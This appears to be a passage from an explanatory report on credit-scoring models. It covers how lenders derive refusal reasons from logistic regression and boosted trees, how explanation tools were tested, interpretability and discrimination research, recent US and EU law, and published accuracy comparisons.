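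In a scorecard, the average points for a factor can differ from the points for the factor's average value, and the commentary refers to the average points. Suppose half the reference group earns 0 points for utilisation and half earns 40, so the average is 20. If the group's average utilisation falls in a range worth 35 points, a lender that looks up the points for that average will overstate the applicant's shortfall by 15 points. The two calculations agree for the example model, which has no ranges.

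A lender could be tempted to pick whichever group produces the least awkward reasons. The choice would be easier to defend if the lender made it once, before refusing anyone, and recorded it with the model's documentation.

### Why a global importance list cannot serve

Nair and colleagues, who work on model risk at the US bank Wells Fargo, give an example with two refused applicants that shows why a lender can't draw reasons from a ranking of inputs for the whole model. They simulated 50,000 credit card customers with ten inputs and fitted a neural network, with monotonic constraints on six of the inputs. By permutation importance, the age of the credit file ranked far above everything else, and the number of credit inquiries in the past year came second. (An inquiry occurs when a lender requests someone's credit history.)

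The cutoff was a 25% risk of default. The two refused applicants had predicted risks of 29% and 86%, and the reference profile had a risk of 1.6%.

| Share of the log-odds gap | Applicant with 29% risk | Applicant with 86% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit file | 59.5% | 26.5% |
| Inquiries, past 12 months | 31.2% | 0% |
| Accounts 30 or more days late, past 12 months | 0% | 31.3% |
| Amount currently past due | 0% | 28.9% |

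The global ranking happens to match the reasons for the first applicant's refusal. The second applicant had made no inquiries, so a notice based on the ranking would have given a false reason and might have left out the late payments that mattered most. A gain ranking from boosted trees has the same defect. So does a list of standardised coefficients from a logistic regression, but the lender can easily calculate the real reasons for a refusal from the coefficients and the applicant's file.

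The reference in this example is much safer than a typical accepted applicant. The applicant with a 29% risk missed the cutoff by only 0.22 on the log-odds scale, but the explanation divides up the full gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. It therefore mostly describes how this person differs from a very safe applicant. A comparison with accepted applicants whose risk was just under the cutoff might have ranked the reasons differently.

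### Reasons from boosted trees

Nair and colleagues' method is baseline Shapley, which uses the averaging over orderings from the previous section but compares the applicant with a single reference profile. For two inputs, the contribution of the first is

½ × [*f*(*a*₁, *a*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *a*₂)] + ½ × [*f*(*a*₁, *r*₂) − *f*(*r*₁, *r*₂)]

where *f* is the model's log-odds, *a* the applicant's values and *r* the reference's. The formula changes the first input from the reference's value to the applicant's, once with the second input at the applicant's value and once at the reference's, and averages the two effects. In a logistic regression without interactions both effects are the same, so the result is the familiar coefficient × difference. With *K* inputs the method needs 2^*K* runs of the model, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty. Nair and colleagues consider twenty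 still manageable.

For a logistic regression, the lender can compare an applicant with a group's average values, because comparing the applicant with each member and averaging the contributions gives the same answer. This shortcut doesn't work for trees. In the small tree from earlier sections, the refused applicant has a missed payment and high utilisation, and so a 40% risk. Two kinds of accepted applicant have a 10% risk: people with a missed payment and low utilisation, and people with a clean record and a file less than three years old. A comparison group might contain one of each, the second with 80% utilisation.

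| Percentage points of risk | Against missed payment, low utilisation | Against clean record, two-year file | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 32.5 | 16.25 |
| Card utilisation | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Age of file | 0 | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| **Total** | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The leading reason depends on which of these two people the lender compares the applicant with, even though the tree gives both the same risk. A lender using boosted trees should therefore compare the applicant with many real people, one at a time, and average the results. Averaging the people's files first would create someone with half a missed payment, whom the tree would have to send down one branch or the other.

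Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice of those people matters. They simulated credit bureau records with a known risk formula, fitted boosted trees to 100,000 of them, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They sorted the inputs into six groups, such as revolving credit (card balance, limit and utilisation) and delinquency. They then compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had barely passed, running the model 64 times per comparison. They repeated the exercise five times.

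Delinquency was the leading reason for 57% of refused applicants and revolving credit for 26%. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed the leading reason for only 7%. Keeping the fitted model but comparing each applicant with the 50 near-passers who most resembled them, instead of a random 50, changed it for 32%. In this simulation, the choice of reference group affected the leading reason much more than the model's errors did, although real credit data would probably be harder to model than records generated from a formula.

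The most extreme case is a person with a recent serious delinquency who uses 53% of a $30,809 card limit. This applicant differs from random near-passers by 1.76 on the log-odds scale. Delinquency contributes 1.87 to that gap and revolving credit −0.07, because the random near-passers also use 53% of their limits on average. The similar near-passers have all been delinquent too, but they use only 27% on average. Compared with them, revolving credit contributes 1.14 and delinquency 0.61. A lender would therefore list card use as the first reason if it used the similar group, but would have no basis for mentioning it if it used the random group.

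Comparing an applicant with similar people has some appeal because it shows what separated the applicant from others with the same troubles who got credit. But the commentary describes averages over all applicants or all those who scored near the passing mark, and a method that changes the leading reason for a third of refusals may not count as substantially similar. A lender that prefers to compare similar people should at least check how often the four disclosed reasons would differ.

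Trees can also give the same applicant an accurate reason that misleads. This person's oldest account is more than 24 years old, yet file age contributes +0.40 compared with the random near-passers. Sudjianto and Burakov designed their risk formula so that older files are riskier at high utilisation. The notice might therefore list "Age of credit file", and the applicant would naturally assume that the file was too new.

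Nair and colleagues argue that credit models should satisfy monotonic constraints wherever experts expect a factor to affect risk in a consistent direction, because otherwise the models won't yield reasonable explanations. A constraint on file age would prevent the model from treating an older file as riskier. But if older files really were riskier for some people, the constraint would make the model less accurate for them, and the more reasonable explanation would come from the constrained model rather than the original.

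They also object that trees predict in steps. The small tree gives someone with a missed payment a 10% risk at 60% utilisation and a 40% risk at 61%, and they see no way to justify that jump to the applicant. A scorecard that divides its inputs into ranges has the same problem, as they acknowledge, and an ensemble of many trees usually has smaller steps. Any cutoff also creates a step in the decision. Under the example's smooth formula, an applicant with a risk of 10.9% gets a loan and one with 11.1% does not.

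### What conditional weight of evidence adds

A factor's conditional weight of evidence, which Sudjianto and Burakov proposed in October 2026, is the log-odds of default given the applicant's whole file minus the log-odds given everything except that factor. Unlike a scorecard's weight of evidence, it depends on the rest of the file. In their example from the first section, the card data multiplied the odds by 2.25, so the conditional weight of evidence for the card data is the logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81.

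One way to estimate how much the card data contributed to a prediction is to train a second model to predict the boosted model's probabilities without that data, then take the difference between the two models' log-odds. In the simulation, where the true values were known, the typical error of this estimate was between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on the group of inputs. Fitting the second model directly to defaults gave errors of 0.15 to 0.21. Even the smaller errors can obscure the effect of a weak factor. For instalment debt, the estimates were about as inaccurate as assuming a value of zero for everyone.

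Sudjianto and Burakov say that this measure does not by itself supply reasons for a refusal. It compares the applicant's risk with that of people whose files are otherwise the same, whether or not those people would pass. For the applicant with the $30,809 limit, the true conditional weight of evidence for revolving credit was 1.05, so the card data nearly tripled the odds of default. But this person scored slightly better on revolving credit than the random near-passers, so revolving credit can't have been a reason for the refusal when they are the comparison group.

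Conditional weight of evidence can also understate a factor's effect on the score. When factors such as delinquency and card use overlap, each can add little information beyond the other, even if the model takes many points off for both. Among the refused applicants, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average, but its average conditional weight of evidence was only 0.19. The measure may help a credit analyst judge whether a factor adds new information about an applicant, but the notice has to explain the score.

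### Testing the explanation tools

A lender with a logistic regression can check its reasons for a refusal with a calculator. For more complex models, most lenders will rely on software. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested how well such software works. Seven companies applied their tools to the same credit card models, and the researchers also tested several open-source tools. The four main models were a logistic regression with more than forty inputs, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with several hundred inputs. All four used records from a US credit bureau for 2009 to 2017.

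Nobody knew the correct explanation for each refusal, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They took the inputs that a tool had named, changed them in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They compared this with the fall from changing randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the named ones. They also checked whether other applicants who resembled the refused person on the named inputs were likely to be refused.

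Some tools passed these tests reliably, even on the complex models. Others did no better than a random choice of inputs, and changing the inputs they named sometimes moved the predicted risk in an unexpected direction. The weak tools also did poorly on simple models, although the gap between good and bad tools was widest on complex ones. Many tools based on Shapley attribution did well but some did not, which FinRegLab suggests may reflect differences in implementation and data sampling. A lender therefore cannot tell from the name of the method whether a tool is reliable. A lender with a logistic regression could give worse reasons by using a poor tool instead of the coefficients.

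The tests show only that a tool found inputs that change the prediction. A tool could do that while comparing applicants with a group that Regulation B does not mention. The data provider had also masked the descriptions of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't test how well the tools' output can be turned into the wording of a notice.

Good tools tended to agree, but less so on the complex models, whose inputs include many versions of nearly the same fact. In an example from Blattner and colleagues, mortgage delinquency may be one input in a traditional logistic regression but three in a machine learning model (30, 60 and 90 days late). Two tools might then identify different versions of the same delinquency. Most of the disagreement disappeared once the researchers accounted for correlations and grouped related inputs.

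Grouping also makes notices more informative. In Nair and colleagues' example, three of the four largest contributions for the applicant with an 86% risk were measures of late payment, so three of the four reasons in a notice that listed inputs separately would have described the same problem. Treated as a single factor, late payment accounts for 76% of the gap.

In a logistic regression without interactions, a lender can add up the contributions of related inputs to get the group's exact contribution. If the model has interactions, the sum can differ from the result of changing the whole group at once. In the same example, the separate contributions of the two measures of debt add up to −0.17, but the group's contribution is −0.33. A lender that wants to report groups from boosted trees should therefore calculate each group's contribution directly. It still has to decide on the wording,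 because a large contribution from revolving credit could reflect a high balance, a low limit or the ratio of the two.

Some refusals result from a combination of factors. FinRegLab describes a model in which late mortgage payments indicate much more risk when the mortgage is $200,000 than when it is $50,000. Shapley attribution would divide the combined effect between late payments and mortgage balance, and the notice to the applicant could list both without saying that they matter together. People in the field disagree about whether such a notice is specific enough. Explaining the combination could hurt applicants if it led them to pay down the mortgage and miss payments on other debts.

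Lenders who use a language model to write the notice should not let it choose the reasons. Geng and colleagues gave three commercial language models a ranking of factors for loans from LendingClub, and the models almost always reproduced the leading factors correctly. When the models had to infer the ranking from the applicant's details and the prediction, their rankings matched the credit model's poorly. Worked examples in the prompt helped with the logistic regression but not consistently with XGBoost. Newer language models might do better, but they don't need to infer the ranking, because the lender can calculate it.

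### Reasons and advice

A reason explains why the applicant's score was low compared with someone else's, while advice describes a change that would lead to approval. In the example, the refused applicant has log-odds of −0.7, and the 11% cutoff corresponds to −2.09.

The missed payment is the leading reason when the applicant is compared with people who barely pass. Yet removing it would only lower the log-odds to −1.6, a risk of 17%, and the lender would still refuse. Reducing utilisation from 80% to 10% would be enough by itself, although utilisation is only the second reason. If the missed payment dropped off the record, reducing utilisation to 55% would be enough. The applicant cannot learn any of this from the list "missed payments, card utilisation, age of credit file".

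Nair and colleagues point out that a lender could use the nearest point on the acceptance boundary as the reference, which would show the applicant the smallest change that leads to approval. To find that point, someone has to decide how many points of utilisation count as the same distance as one missed payment. The boundary is also an estimate, and each applicant would have a different reference, which may be hard to explain to customers. They suggest limiting the search to inputs that people can change.

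US law does not require such advice. Consumer Compliance Outlook reports that some participants in a 2020 CFPB event proposed adding it to notices. FinRegLab's findings suggest that it would be harder to give for machine learning models, but even with a simple model, somebody must decide which changes are feasible and how soon. Boosted trees add a further difficulty because their predicted risk changes in steps. In the small tree, lowering utilisation from 80% to 61% would not change the refused applicant's predicted risk, but reaching 60% would cut it by 30 percentage points. The lender may also refit the model and move the step before the applicant has paid down the card.

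European law comes closer to requiring this kind of information. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). The case arose after a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

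The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would suffice. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

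A European lender therefore could not meet this duty by sending the refused applicant the example model's three coefficients and constant. It could instead say that 10% utilisation would have led to approval and that a clean payment record alone would not. The lender can work this out from the formula with logistic regression, or by rerunning the model on altered files with boosted trees. A US notice that lists only the names of the principal factors would probably fall short of the European standard, because it does not show how any of them affected the result.

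## Do readable coefficients help reviewers find errors and discrimination?

Supporters of logistic regression often assume that reviewers check a model better when they can read its coefficients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes their usual example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death.

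The rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia reflected a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' death rate low. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team took the rule to the project's doctors, who worked out the explanation.

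The researchers could have fixed the neural network's handling of asthma, for instance by retraining it without that input. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell whether it had learned similar errors. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they, too, received aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could set the asthma coefficient to zero or make it positive.

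The case shows that a readable model can expose a mistake that accuracy tests miss, since the asthma pattern also held in the test data. The case is weaker evidence that people reliably spot such mistakes. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up a curve for each input, plus a few interactions, to 14,199 patients from the project. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The original researchers had not recognised either pattern. Their logistic regression, which had 46 inputs, had probably learned both, in which case its readers overlooked two suspicious coefficients.

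The same could happen at a bank that phones customers with past arrears before each payment is due. If the calls work, past arrears will get a negative coefficient, and a reviewer checking signs should ask why. A gain ranking for boosted trees would not reveal the problem because gain has no sign. But the reviewer could switch past arrears on and off in each borrower's file and see which way the prediction moves. Software can do this for every input. The check is quicker with logistic regression, but the reviewer still has to know enough about lending to find the result odd.

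### How much of a model can a person read?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes that linear models as a class are interpretable. He calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input and coefficient has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with too many inputs is not simulatable, and one with heavily processed inputs is not decomposable. Both still have a training procedure that people understand, with a unique solution.

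The three-input example model is both simulatable and decomposable. Hoadley's scorecard, with 162 weights, is hardly simulatable. Lipton argues that a large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By the same reasoning, the small tree from the first section is easier to grasp than Hoadley's scorecard.

Linear models often need processed inputs to be competitively accurate, and processing can make their coefficients hard to interpret. Boosted trees can use card balances as they are, but the developer of a linear model might replace them with the ratio of the three-month average to the twelve-month average and then recode that ratio by its weight of evidence. A coefficient of −0.6 on the recoded ratio means little to a loan officer.

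Despite Lipton's objection, a scorecard is less opaque than an ensemble of 10,000 trees, because a reviewer can read it one line at a time. But Lipton is right that no one can test a claim about interpretability without first defining the term. For a bank, a useful definition would be that a model is more interpretable if reviewers catch more of its mistakes.

### Experiments on catching mistakes

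Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. The researchers varied whether people could see the coefficients and whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight.

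In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. Those given a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were the best at guessing its predictions. However, on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its coefficients hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates, because the model was more accurate than they were.

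The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not (*p* = 0.003). For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts.

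| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Less correction |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

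Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. The researchers suggest alerting users to unusual cases and having them make their own estimate first. A lender could take both steps with its loan officers, whichever kind of model it uses.

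The participants were laypeople judging the prices of individual apartments, much as a loan officer judges individual applications. A validator's task is closer to what the researchers did when they designed the experiment. They saw from the $350,000 coefficient that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and picked apartments that would expose the flaw. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. So the coefficients helped experts find a weakness in the model but seem to have hindered people who were using it to judge individual cases.

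Experts can also miss problems in a model or its data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and tested whether they would notice six common problems, most of them planted in the data. Six participants had an additive model with a curve for each input, and five had boosted trees with Shapley charts. On average they noticed 2.5 of the problems. Only three realised that two inputs recorded the same information about education, and one realised that three job categories were different names for federal employment. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

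For one of the planted errors, the researchers entered 38 as the age of a tenth of the high earners, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. The additive model's curve showed the spike clearly, but one participant used the curve to justify the error, commenting: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few voiced a specific suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Participants shown the additive model's charts read them more accurately than those shown Shapley charts, and were more likely to doubt the model when the charts were wrong. This is some support for readable models, since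 logistic regression is an additive model whose curves are straight lines. But the participants read graphs, and a table of coefficients may be harder or easier to use.

Recent experiments with people who review financial cases have had mixed results. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The reviewers saw a risk score with one of eight versions of Shapley attribution, or with no explanation. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate. The odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and they are uncertain enough that a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. The main analysis pools logistic regressions with boosted trees, so it doesn't show whether reviewers did better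 with one than the other.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a more favourable result from an experiment with loan applications. Participants were more accurate with explanations based on the applicants' features than with other forms of AI assistance. This is moderate evidence at best, because the *p*-value was 0.035 and the study tested several hypotheses. Compliance staff did not review a table of coefficients in any of these experiments, so the assumption that they would catch more errors that way still rests mostly on cases like the asthma rule.

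### Discrimination in plain view

Discrimination may be easier to catch than a subtle data error, because reviewers know what to look for. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a loan or a job from each of twelve pairs. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both.

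The screen showed the generic AI's grades, such as two pluses for being a man and two minuses for being a woman. The researchers also told participants that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed its advice as readily as others followed the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias in participants' choices but not nationality bias, because people could override its advice to suit their own preferences.

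The participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed, so following a discriminatory but predictive grade could earn them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A compliance officer has different incentives and may have the power to reject the model. Still, showing the professionals that the AI used gender was not enough.

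### What a coefficient absorbs when a trait is left out

US lenders may not use traits such as race or sex to judge creditworthiness, so a reviewer will rarely find one among the inputs. But leaving a trait out of the formula does not remove its influence on the coefficients. Suppose default depends on file age *x* and on membership of a protected group, *g*, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

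log-odds = *a* + *bx* + *cg*

Here *c* need not be an effect of membership itself. It may reflect something the lender has not recorded, such as family wealth. If members tend to have shorter files, file age partly predicts membership, and the best straight-line prediction is

*g* ≈ *m* + *nx*

Putting this into the first formula gives

log-odds ≈ (*a* + *cm*) + (*b* + *cn*)*x*

The regression without *g* therefore gives file age a coefficient of about *b* + *cn* instead of *b*. The extra term is the group's association with default (*c*) multiplied by the change in the share of members for each year of file age (*n*). The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. If the model has other inputs, *n* is the change with those inputs held fixed.

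In the example model, the coefficient of file age is −0.05. Suppose members make up 30% of applicants with four-year files, and this share falls by 2.5 percentage points with each extra year of file age, whatever the other inputs. At least two quite different situations could then produce this coefficient.

| | Members riskier than their files suggest | Members safer than their files suggest |
|---|---|---|
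| Association of membership with log-odds (*c*) | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Coefficient of file age with membership in the model (*b*) | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Coefficient of file age without membership | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| True risk of members with the refused applicant's file | 40% | 27% |
| True risk of non-members with the same file | 31% | 36% |

The model predicts 33% for all of them. In one situation this understates the members' risk. In the other it overstates their risk, and they may be denied credit they would have repaid. In both situations, a reviewer who reads the formula sees a coefficient of −0.05, which has the expected sign and a plausible size.

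Boosted trees also pick up an omitted trait through correlated variables, and can do so more thoroughly than logistic regression. A short credit file may be weak evidence that an applicant has the trait, but strong evidence when combined with certain types of account and a certain loan size. Trees can treat that combination differently even if the modeler never specified it.

### Inspecting inputs

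In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues that checking a model's inputs can't establish whether it discriminates. She considers three ways to control the inputs: excluding protected traits, excluding their proxies, and allowing only inputs approved in advance. She finds that none of them achieves its own aim. Inputs in large datasets are so closely correlated that nobody can rule out that a model takes account of race, even if race is not an input.

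Gillis supports the argument with a simulated lender, described in her slides for *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023). The simulation uses mortgage applications from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston with simulated defaults. The lender fits a model to 2,000 past customers, and Gillis examines its predictions for 2,000 new ones. In an essay for the *University of Chicago Law Review*, Gillis and Spiess also simulate a lender with real mortgage data. They report that restricting the inputs can have little effect on gaps between groups, and can even widen gaps in price.

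The table above shows how leaving a trait out of a model can hurt the group that the omission was meant to protect. If members of the group are safer than their short files suggest, a model that excludes membership overestimates their risk, and including membership lowers the estimate. Because the defaults in Gillis's simulation are artificial, it cannot show how large such effects are at real lenders. Her argument depends only on the weaker claim that outcomes can differ greatly even when the inputs are acceptable.

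Reviewers can still catch the direct use of a forbidden trait by checking a model's inputs, even when outcomes do not reveal it. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.1 to every woman's log-odds of default, but women have slightly better payment records than men. Approval rates might then be equal, and a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would miss the problem, but one who read the list of inputs would see it. The reviewer does not need coefficients for this, because a boosted model also has a list of inputs, and if the law forbids any use of a trait, its presence on the list is enough to show a violation.

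*Algorithmic Accountability* makes a stronger case for reviewing inputs. It proposes a statistical test for each input, based on court decisions about employment discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. It argues that policies focused on outputs may allow illegitimate discrimination, or may require corrections that are themselves unlikely to be lawful. The second problem is a real one for a lender that wants to close a gap between groups by treating them differently. But testing inputs statistically involves much more than reading them, and would presumably require data on who belongs to which group.

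### The law since July 2026

How much outcome evidence a US lender needs now depends on the product and the state. Until this year, Regulation B and its commentary stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. Under this test, also known as disparate impact, a lender can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the harm was unintended.

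The CFPB's *Final Rule* (2026), effective 21 July, removes the effects test from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB had never taken this position in the regulation's nearly 50 years. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

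The amendment makes reviewing a model's inputs relatively more important to federal supervision of card and personal loans, because a protected trait among them would be direct evidence of discrimination. A neutral-looking input can also be evidence if the lender chose it to exclude a group, but proof of that is more likely to be in emails than in coefficients.

A lender would be unwise to stop testing outcomes. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, still allows disparate-impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, and several states allow them under their own laws. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) also points out that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A bank that uses one scorecard for card applicants nationwide may therefore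 face different legal tests of the same coefficients in different states.

### Testing outcomes

An outcome test compares a model's results across groups. The simplest version compares approval rates or prices. Another compares predicted defaults with actual defaults in each group, which would distinguish the two situations in the file-age table. If the predicted risk is 33% for both groups, but 27% of members and 36% of non-members default, the model overstates the members' risk. Both tests need only the model's outputs and the borrowers' records, so they work equally well for logistic regression and boosted trees.

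The two tests can give opposite results. Where group members are riskier than their files suggest, they may still be refused more often because their files are short. Their lower approval rate then suggests that the model disadvantages them. But they also default more often than predicted, so by the second test the model favours them. Someone has to decide which comparison matters, and the law does not always specify one.

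Outcome tests also need data that lenders often lack. US mortgage lenders generally have to record applicants' race and sex, but the law restricts asking about them for most other credit. Lenders and regulators therefore often estimate race from names and addresses, which makes comparisons between groups less accurate. Reviewers can compare predicted and actual defaults only for people who got loans.

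Once a test has found a gap, readable coefficients become useful again because they show which inputs produce it. Suppose that, on average, members have files six years shorter than other applicants', utilisation five points higher, and 0.1 more missed payments. In the example model, these differences add 0.30, 0.10 and 0.09 to members' average log-odds. File age therefore accounts for about 60% of the gap, and the lender can look first for a way to rely on it less. An earlier section described many near-equal models, which suggests that the lender may find a version with a smaller gap and almost the same accuracy.

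With boosted trees, the lender can average Shapley attributions within each group and compare them, though this takes more computation and requires choosing reference applicants. It can also refit the model without file age and repeat the outcome test. This is useful with logistic regression too, because the remaining coefficients may change when the model is refitted and make up for much of what file age had contributed.

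## How much accuracy does a readable model cost?

Logistic regression is easier for reviewers to read than boosted trees, but it may rank borrowers less accurately. On credit data, the loss ranges from almost nothing to several AUC points, depending heavily on how developers prepare the inputs and run the test. One AUC point is 0.01, or one more correctly ranked pair of borrowers in every hundred. Supervisors expect banks to justify added complexity with better performance, so a bank needs to compare the models on its own portfolio.

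### Published comparisons

*Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015), the usual reference, compared 41 classifiers on eight retail credit datasets. Ensembles performed best, particularly random forests and ensembles that mix different kinds of model. Kanziga and colleagues put the ensembles' advantage in that study at 3 to 5 AUC points. The 2015 study predates XGBoost, and half of its datasets are not public.

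Newer results vary much more. Kanziga and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.719 for logistic regression and 0.775 for XGBoost on records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan. Schwartz and colleagues found 0.665 and 0.669 on LendingClub loans. The gap in Pratama and Tseng's loan data, described earlier, was 7 points.

In *FINDR*, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) compared logistic regression with a neural network on eight public datasets. The network gained at most 1.7 points on six of them, and did slightly worse on two of those six. It gained 5.5 points on the Taiwan data and 18.7 on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 US borrowers. They also fitted boosted trees with CatBoost and report that these typically performed close to their other models.

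Boosted trees may no longer be the most accurate alternative. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 classification methods on 14 credit default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*. Recent tabular foundation models, in particular TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Developers train these large networks in advance on many tables, most of them synthetic. A lender supplies its past borrowers' records and outcomes together with a new application, and the network returns a prediction without being fitted to that lender's data. It therefore produces neither coefficients nor a gain ranking.

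### What makes the gap larger or smaller

The 18.7-point gap on Give Me Some Credit is weak evidence of how accurate readable models can be. Medina-Olivares and colleagues recoded the categorical inputs by weight of evidence but only standardised the continuous ones, so their logistic regression had to fit a straight line to each continuous input. It reached 0.669, against 0.856 for the network. The two scorecards by Poretschkin and Naeven in the first section appear to use the same data, since the number of borrowers and the default rate match, and both reached about 0.85. The test samples may differ, but hardly by enough to explain 18 points. The scorecards seem to have recovered nearly all of the loss by dividing the inputs into ranges.

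On the Taiwan data, Kanziga and colleagues grouped their inputs into ranges and recoded them by weight of evidence, but their logistic regression still trailed XGBoost by 5.6 points. A likely reason is that a scorecard leaves out interactions. The ranges may also have been too coarse.

More detailed data can improve accuracy more than a more complex model does. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) treats an account's daily behaviour as a curve and uses that curve as an input to a logistic regression. Its AUC was 0.8996, against 0.8902 for a standard logistic regression and 0.8940 for XGBoost, though the lead over XGBoost was not statistically significant. With only month-end values, the new model's AUC fell to 0.8920, so most of its improvement over the standard logistic regression came from daily behaviour within the month.

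Boosted trees need enough data to find curves and interactions that logistic regression assumes are absent. A lender with a new product and few known outcomes can therefore reasonably expect to lose little accuracy by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees. That expectation doesn't extend to foundation models, for which Baesens and colleagues found the largest gains in small samples and where defaults were rare.

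Most comparisons test a model on a random sample of borrowers from the same period as the training data, but a lender predicts for later applicants, whose circumstances may have changed. Schwartz and colleagues fitted their models to LendingClub loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018, and XGBoost led by only 0.3 points. This fits the statistician David Hand's older argument that apparent progress in classifiers is often smaller than the uncertainty from changing populations and from the design of the test. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 19 public credit datasets from the company zypl.ai, cites Hand's argument as a reason to focus on how to test models instead of ranking them. The gap may also be small because Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, or because the top input in both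 was the applicant's FICO score, which already summarises much of a credit file and may have left little for XGBoost to improve on.

Even splitting the data by date can overstate a model's accuracy. A loan issued just before the cut-off date has no known outcome when the test period begins, but researchers working years later include it in training with its eventual outcome. If they keep only finished loans, the latest ones in the training data are disproportionately those that defaulted or were repaid early. Liashkov and colleagues avoid this by scoring each application as it arrives, using only outcomes that would have been known by then. But their stream of applications has no calendar dates, so they can't test how the models would perform in a recession.

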